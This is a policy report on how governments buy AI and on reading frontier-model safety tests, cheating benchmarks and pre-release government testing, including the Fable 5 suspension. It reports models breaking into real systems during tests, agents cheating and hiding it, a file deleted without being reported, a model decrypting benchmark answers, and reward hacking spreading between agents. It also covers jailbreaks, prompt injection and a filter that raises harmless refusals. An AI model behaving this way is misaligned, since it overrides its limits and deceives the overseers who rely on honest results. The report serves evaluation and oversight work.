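Small cities have almost no leverage over large software firms. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 so that local governments could share AI policies and purchasing documents, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies. The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers, on subjects such as training data, performance and the conditions in which a system works badly. A companion vendor agreement requires an incident response plan, repairs after an incident, and a way for the city to monitor and audit performance. OMB no longer asks federal agencies to include such incident terms in their contracts.

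Suppliers' answers on AI fact sheets often lack detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government, and scored 39 completed fact sheets against a published transparency rubric. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top mark. They gave no performance results on 21 sheets, and on 18 of those they mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports.

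The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers knew that competitors could read what they wrote, because the coalition posts many of the sheets and public records laws can expose the rest. Some also treated the sheet as an advertisement. Others could not answer because they had built on another company's model and its developer had not told them about its training data. The claims assistant's integrator is in the same position, so redesigning the form would not help it.

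Kuehnert and colleagues advise cities to use the fact sheet to start a conversation and to rely on audits, pilots or their own tests for evidence. One privacy specialist described a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use it as a "gotcha". The study covers voluntary and largely public disclosure, so it doesn't show what suppliers would reveal in a confidential bid if leaving a question blank meant losing. Confidentiality would remove the fear of competitors seeing the answers, but an integrator would still lack knowledge of its own model.

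### Purchases that skip the reviewers

All these documents depend on someone questioning the supplier before the city starts using its product, but often nobody does. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (first circulated as *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*), Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The employees described many ways to acquire AI without a competitive process. Staff can use free tools, accept donated software, or pay with a city purchasing card if the price is below a set limit. A city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without renegotiating the terms.

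Those spending limits made more sense when price was a fair guide to risk. Suppose a city lets staff spend up to $10,000 without review. A benefits office could buy 40 caseworkers chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month each, for $9,600 a year, without telling the IT department. If the caseworkers then pasted in medical records and asked for a recommendation, the city would have a version of the claims assistant with no tests, no contract terms and nobody responsible for it. Federal agencies have a similar problem, as FEMA's untested planning tool showed.

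Cities also get AI through software they already use. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some suppliers had added AI features under existing contracts and would not let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Dropping the software that runs a city's email or payroll is much harder.

When cities did ask questions, many suppliers cited intellectual property and withheld basic information, including error rates for different demographic groups and whether they would train on city data. A supplier of gunshot detectors shared no performance evaluations, so the city's staff had to devise their own measures. One privacy manager said her department could ask for a model's statistical scores but had no way to tell whether they were good.

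The researchers conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. They base this on what employees told them and did not count purchases. They found the seven cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. The results probably look better than the national picture as a result, because employees of smaller cities felt less prepared and knew of fewer resources. The interviews took place when the coalition was only months old, and its templates may have made refusals less common since then.

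Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that does not depend on price. One built it into its online purchasing system, so staff could be fairly confident of catching new AI tools. Reviewing AI regardless of price seems the most useful idea in the study for other governments, because a review triggered by the use of AI can catch a free chatbot as well as a $2 million contract.

Reviewers also need the power to stop a purchase. In one city where AI purchases had to pass a review, a supplier told the IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", and she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers who got similar answers could only advise, and many of those purchases went ahead.

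## What do safety-test results tell a government buyer?

If the integrator attached the developer's system card to its bid, the benefits agency would get a long document full of percentages. Most would have nothing to do with disability claims, and the rest would describe the developer's model rather than the finished assistant. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the testers measured to get any such result and what claims that measurement supports.

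### Five kinds of test

Developers mainly test for dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, honesty, agent behaviour and bias.

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure the most a model can do, so testers often switch off its safeguards. The results mainly concern national security. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

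To test resistance to misuse, testers usually leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. The claims assistant faces a different attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in uploaded letters.

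Honesty tests check whether a model invents facts, expresses false confidence or misreports its own actions. Testers assess agent behaviour by giving the model tools and a goal and watching for forbidden shortcuts. They test for bias by comparing its answers about people who differ in only one respect, such as sex or first language.

| Type of test | Value to the benefits agency | Value to national security officials |
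|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Low for judging claims, though attackers could use the same model against the agency's network | High |
| Resistance to misuse | High for hidden instructions, low for weapons | High |
| Honesty | High, because it covers invented rules | Moderate |
| Agent behaviour | Moderate, and high if the assistant can change records | High |
| Bias | High | Low |

A developer's system card usually summarises several of these tests, but it can omit something important. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but included no check for cheating.

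Readers can also miss the importance of a warning that the card does contain. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two behaviours, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both behaviours in earlier system cards, but a contracting officer who read about "motivated reasoning" there would probably not have foreseen that a model would break into real systems.

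Developers differ greatly in how much they disclose. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by university researchers. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since added indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index measures openness, so a company could score well and still sell an unsafe model.

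### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the developer reports that the model answered 300 questions about benefit rules without inventing a rule. If the model's failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%, consistent with the 299 clean drafts the agency needed for its own 1% limit. For any large number of clean tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that number.

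The assistant handles 100,000 claims a year, with 24 requests to the model per file, one for each document. That is 200,000 requests a month. At a 1% failure rate, it would fail 2,000 times a month. The real number might be much lower, but 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out 2,000.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Monthly failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
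| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

A few failures raise the upper limit quickly. If the model invents a rule in 3 of 300 answers, the measured rate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%, or roughly 5,000 failures a month. If it does so in 300 of 30,000 answers, the measured rate is still 1%, but the upper limit is only about 1.1%. An agency cannot tell these cases apart if the supplier reports "1%" without the number of tests.

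Much smaller samples can show that a dangerous capability exists. A model that breaks into a network in 12 attempts out of 12 very probably has a true success rate above 78% on that network, and even one genuine success would show that it can break in. A national security official can therefore have good reason for alarm after a dozen runs, although that many correct decisions would be too few to show that a system for deciding benefit claims is reliable.

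### When the tests do not resemble the work

The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose all 300 test questions came with short typed letters, but long scans make up 60% of the agency's requests. If the assistant fails on 5% of the requests with long scans and none of the others, it fails on 3% of all requests, or 6,000 a month. That is three times the limit, even though the developer calculated the limit correctly.

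Adding a few long scans to the test might not reveal the problem. If 30 of the 300 documents were long scans, an assistant that fails on 5% of long scans would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score.

The calculation also fails against attackers, because they choose their inputs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives a 2.9% chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At the benefits agency, an applicant who found a hidden instruction that worked could post it online, and thousands of others could copy it into their letters.

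Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 once guessed that it was taking a web-search benchmark, identified which one and decrypted the answers. Anthropic reported the case in March 2026, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

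A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would at work, or worse, because it treats real systems as part of an exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a model that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers could not tell how far the model had believed it was in a "fictional test scenario". The benefits agency can reduce this problem by putting its test files in the ordinary queue, with the same format and instructions as real claims.

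### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

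A gap that large cannot be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones might be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should give little weight to its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%.

An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. Gray Swan averages the rates from the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model would be useless to an agency whose work resembled the scenario where it always cheated. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, and an agency should read those before it looks at the ranking.

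Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. An agency worried about hidden instructions in letters could choose the wrong model if it relied on scores for cheating.

Other testers have published quite different figures for what sounds like the same behaviour. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of its hacking tests, and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate among the models listed in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, which also gives the number of runs. Kouremetis, of the security firm Dreadnode, audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 hacking tasks and counted how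 many successes depended on cheating.

| Tester | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Share of runs with cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| AISI | Share of 475 hacking-test runs per model in which it tried to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis | Share of successful hacking attempts that involved cheating, without an anti-cheating instruction | 37.1% across all models |

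These figures can all be right because they measure different things. A buyer therefore can't tell which model cheats more by comparing one supplier's rate from AISI with another's from Gray Swan.

Cheating also inflates other scores. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Testers can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit it. Human inspectors and AI judges can miss cheating too, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026). That benchmark instead plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes one. The benefits agency could similarly leave a file marked "expected decisions" where the assistant could open it, and log whether it does.

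### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

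AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to know how the model would have done from the intended starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error does not explain why that model failed.

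The safeguards-off result is the useful one for a national security official because it suggests what someone could do with a stolen model or one whose safeguards they had defeated. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, so cost would hardly deter an attacker. The benefits agency should read the result as a warning about its own network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test does not show whether the same model would judge a disability claim correctly.

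A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup, even when the test is run correctly. Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to that model, and 70% with the standard setup. The adapted setup shows what a skilled integrator might get from the model, while the standard one makes it easier to compare models. If suppliers could choose which score to include in a bid, they would include the higher one.

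Test results also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests, but on another it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The "at least once" measure is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but the average matters more for disability claims because a claimant usually gets one decision.

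### Why results expire

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The older version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, so the improvement was probably real. A buyer who knew only the product name could not tell which result applied.

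An integrator can change a model's behaviour without changing the model by giving it a new system prompt (its standing instructions). Kouremetis tried three prompts, and the strictest cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But for four models, a stricter prompt increased cheating, so an integrator can't assume that adding a sensible-looking instruction to the claims assistant will help.

In an OpenAI experiment, telling GPT-6.1 Sol what a safety test was checking changed its score by as much as 74 percentage points, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*.

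Giving an AI system new tools can make an existing failure more harmful. If the claims assistant can only draft recommendations, a hidden instruction can produce a bad draft, which a caseworker may catch. If the integrator later lets the assistant update payment records, the same instruction could send money to the wrong account.

Connecting a model to other agents can also change how it behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% when the cheat had been accepted and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If the integrator splits the assistant into several agents that share their work, the developer's tests of a single agent would give the buyer little information about the new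 system.

GSA's clause requires notice of only some harmful changes, so the agency should not wait for a notice before testing again. It could keep a few hundred test files with known answers and run the assistant on them whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change. It would also have to replace some of the files regularly, in case the integrator tunes the assistant to them.

### The minimum useful disclosure

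Seven facts would let a buyer avoid most of these mistakes. Suppose the developer's system card reports only that the model obeyed hidden instructions in 2% of documents. A fuller entry might look like this:

| Fact | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its release date | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Test setup | 400 typed letters and 100 long scans; standard system prompt; no tools | Assuming that the test resembled the agency's work |
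| Safeguards on or off | On | Confusing what the model can do with what customers can make it do |
| Sample size | 500 documents, one attempt each | Treating a small test as proof |
| Failures | 2 typed letters and 8 long scans | Missing a serious weakness inside a good average |
| Known gaps | No handwriting, and no languages except English | Treating an untested case as safe |
| Who ran the test | The developer's own staff, with no outside check | Mistaking a company's claim for independent evidence |

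The overall failure rate is still 2%, but it is 0.5% for typed letters and 8% for long scans. An agency whose archive is mostly long scans would see that it needed a better filter or a different product.

The entry would take the developer little work, because its testers must know most of these facts to calculate the rate. AISI already publishes the number of runs and the computing budget for its simulated attacks. A buyer should not rely on a result if the developer can't state its sample size.

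A supplier should also disclose who paid for the test. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to developers. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether outside evaluations that a company arranges for itself will produce meaningful oversight. Such evaluations can still be accurate, but a buyer should know about the arrangement.

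A developer can disclose all seven facts about a test and the test can still be poor. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests someone built. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on published measures of alignment (how closely a model follows its developers' intentions). A developer should therefore list any training on similar tests under known gaps. Cotra also argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about the largest risks that anyone could cleanly verify. The seven facts are most useful for narrower questions, such as how often a model obeys a hidden instruction.

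### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Disclosing most of the seven facts creates neither problem. An attacker gains little from learning that the developer tested 500 documents, and a rival can't copy a model from its failure count. Gray Swan publishes failure rates but keeps the test questions private, partly so that developers don't train on them. A developer can also report how often an attack worked without publishing the attack.

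Known gaps and detailed failure counts are harder to publish safely. If the developer announced that the model obeys hidden instructions in 8% of long scans, dishonest applicants would know to send long scans. The public card could instead give the overall rate and state that the developer has withheld a breakdown, which the agency would receive in confidence. The developer should also fix the weakness where it can, because attackers may find it anyway.

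A developer can reasonably treat the design of its filters as a trade secret, but it should disclose whether the filters were on during a test. That fact is not much of a secret, and the result is close to meaningless without it. If the integrator needs a confidential detail to configure the assistant safely, the developer can provide it under a nondisclosure agreement.

Like GSA's notice of model changes, a disclosure rule could reward firms that never test. Buyers can counter this by asking for an entry on every risk that matters to them and accepting "not tested" as an answer. The benefits agency would then know to test long scans itself, and it could give more credit to a bidder that looked for the weakness and reported it.

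## Who in government sees a model's test results before release?

The benefits agency is trying to get a failure count from its integrator, but officials in another department may already have tested the same model. Since 2023 the US government has had three ways to learn about frontier models early. President Biden required developers to report test results. The Commerce Department's testing body signed voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump put national security agencies in charge of a third process, most of which is secret.

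### The reporting duty in Order 14110

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or clearly intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model that could help someone build a weapon counted even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse these requests.

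Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report red-team results and what they had done to improve those results. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

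Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so Biden set a provisional threshold based on computing power. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, had to report those too. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach the main threshold at full theoretical speed, or about a month at 40% of that speed.

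Biden based the reporting duty in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, so it covered even developers that sold nothing to the government, which no purchasing rule can do. But the section did not expressly require companies to run any tests.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reporting duty quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty.

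While the duty applied, developers had to report their results to Commerce. Biden told the department to consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence about the thresholds, but section 4.2 did not require it to pass a developer's results to an agency that was considering buying the model.

### Testing by agreement

The second arrangement began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The institute, now called CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

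*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by Anthropic, is the fullest public account of what government testers get from a company whose models they test. Anthropic says it gave both governments' testers several versions of its models, from completely unprotected ones to ones with every safeguard on. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then gradually adapt it to stronger defences. They could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each request, so they knew whether a failed attack had nearly worked. Anthropic also gave them its list of known vulnerabilities and the design of its safeguards. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

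The testers found serious flaws in Anthropic's safeguards. Some of their hidden instructions got past early versions of the filters, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. Later the testers wrote software that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked almost everywhere.

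Anthropic chose which flaws to describe and gave no failure counts, so the account can't show how safe the models were afterwards. It is still good evidence that government testers find problems a developer has missed, and that a developer will make expensive changes in response. Anthropic credits much of this to a long collaboration with the testers, which a single test shortly before launch would not allow.

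CAISI's findings would interest the benefits agency more than anything Commerce collected under Biden, because the testers looked at hidden instructions. But those filters are meant to stop users from misusing the model, so a good result would not show that the claims assistant can resist a doctored medical letter. CAISI's agreement with GSA links it to civilian buyers, but nothing public commits it to sharing with them what it learns from developers in confidence.

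### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials must also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order doesn't publicly define the term, although the designation determines which models developers are asked to share.

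Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The order's 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. If officials got a model on 1 March and used the full period, the partners could have it on 31 March and the public might wait until May. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compares the order with a leaked earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days.

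CAISI lost influence under this arrangement. Trump told the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST, but gave CAISI no role of its own. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, reports suggested that officials wanted national security work on AI to stay with the traditional security agencies. The NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, but it has little reason to check whether a model makes up rules about government benefits.

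Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

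On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

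The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a product over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer that way.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all eight could do it.

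This makes the ban look like an overreaction, but officials may have cared less about those particular flaws than about the risk that users who could easily bypass Fable's safeguards might reach the abilities of Mythos underneath. The Center for AI Safety thought that risk might justify intervention. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing specific to Mythos. The government has not published its own assessment, so the only detailed case available to outsiders comes from Anthropic, which was losing revenue every day.

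Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments.

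Among other things, Anthropic promised to:

- give designated officials earlier access to models that push national security capabilities forward, along with the safeguards
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks
- provide staff and computing power for government testing

None of this mentions agencies that buy the models for ordinary work, though the dispute could have harmed them considerably. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year handles about 5,200 in nineteen days. If the agency had used an assistant that ran on Fable 5, it would have had to process those claims by hand or switch to a model it had not tested, without knowing what was wrong with the old one.

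A smaller problem since the return is that a buyer testing "Fable 5" may be testing two models. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The share of requests sent to Opus 4.8 can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filter. Disability letters should seldom trigger a cybersecurity filter, but an agency should count how often they do.

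The episode also shows the limits of testing before release. The US government, AISI and private firms worked with Anthropic before launch and together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but another company made the finding that led to the ban.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

On 26 June OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6 but released them only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were participating, all approved by the government. OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that this kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news".

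Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The broad release came the next day, thirteen days after the preview began. Google said later in July that it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

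### A finished framework that nobody published

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had finalised its tests, but did not immediately explain how it would report results or what it would measure (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

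Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

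Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. The results are more likely to apply to the released model, but testing this late leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic was able to restructure its safeguards after CAISI found a universal jailbreak because the testers had seen early prototypes. A developer that learned of a comparable flaw three weeks before launch would have to delay the launch or settle for a patch.

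The secrecy immediately caused complaints. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies officials had not briefed might stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' worry that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A trusted partner that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can fix its own networks first and may also build products first.

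The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) covers the suit in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing documents, but in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version appears to have come out since.

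### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and right think the programme amounts to a licensing or approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the programme a "de facto involuntary" approval regime on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's preview.

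A developer loses money every week that a finished model stays unreleased, so officials who can hold it back can ask for other things. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Center for American Progress both worry about this leverage. The institute warns that an administration could start with reasonable safety conditions and move on to controlling what models are allowed to say. The center imagines officials naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. There is no evidence that either has happened, though under unpublished rules the party left out might never find out.

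The administration denies that it licenses models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the bar on mandatory approval and contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, sees it as formalising something companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had its own programme that gave trusted defenders a model before wider release.

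The administration is legally right about Order 14409 itself. A licensing system would make it illegal for a company to release a model without permission, and the order does not. Just Security argues that Trump could not have created such an offence without relying on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or having Congress pass a new one.

In June, Commerce used an existing power to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use two of its models. The requirement lasted eighteen days, and because Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals, it couldn't offer the models to anyone. Every developer with foreign customers now knows that this can happen within hours. OpenAI received its request for a limited preview while Fable was still offline, and that probably affected its answer.

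Anthropic had worked with government testers before launch, and no public evidence shows that it had refused a request about Fable. The Center for American Progress therefore overstates its case when it describes the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests. The shutdown is better evidence that cooperating offers a developer little protection. There is no public case of a developer declining to submit a model, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did. The framework also excludes all open models, so it covers a few companies at most.

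When officials are worried about a model, the arrangement works much like licensing for the largest closed developers, but without some of its protections. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter without details on a Friday evening. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

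Others think the order is too weak. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks it contains the main parts of a workable system but should have made them mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, based on technical facts, that Congress sets out in law. Several laws, some enacted and some only proposed, would require developers to disclose their tests.

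### What secrecy protects

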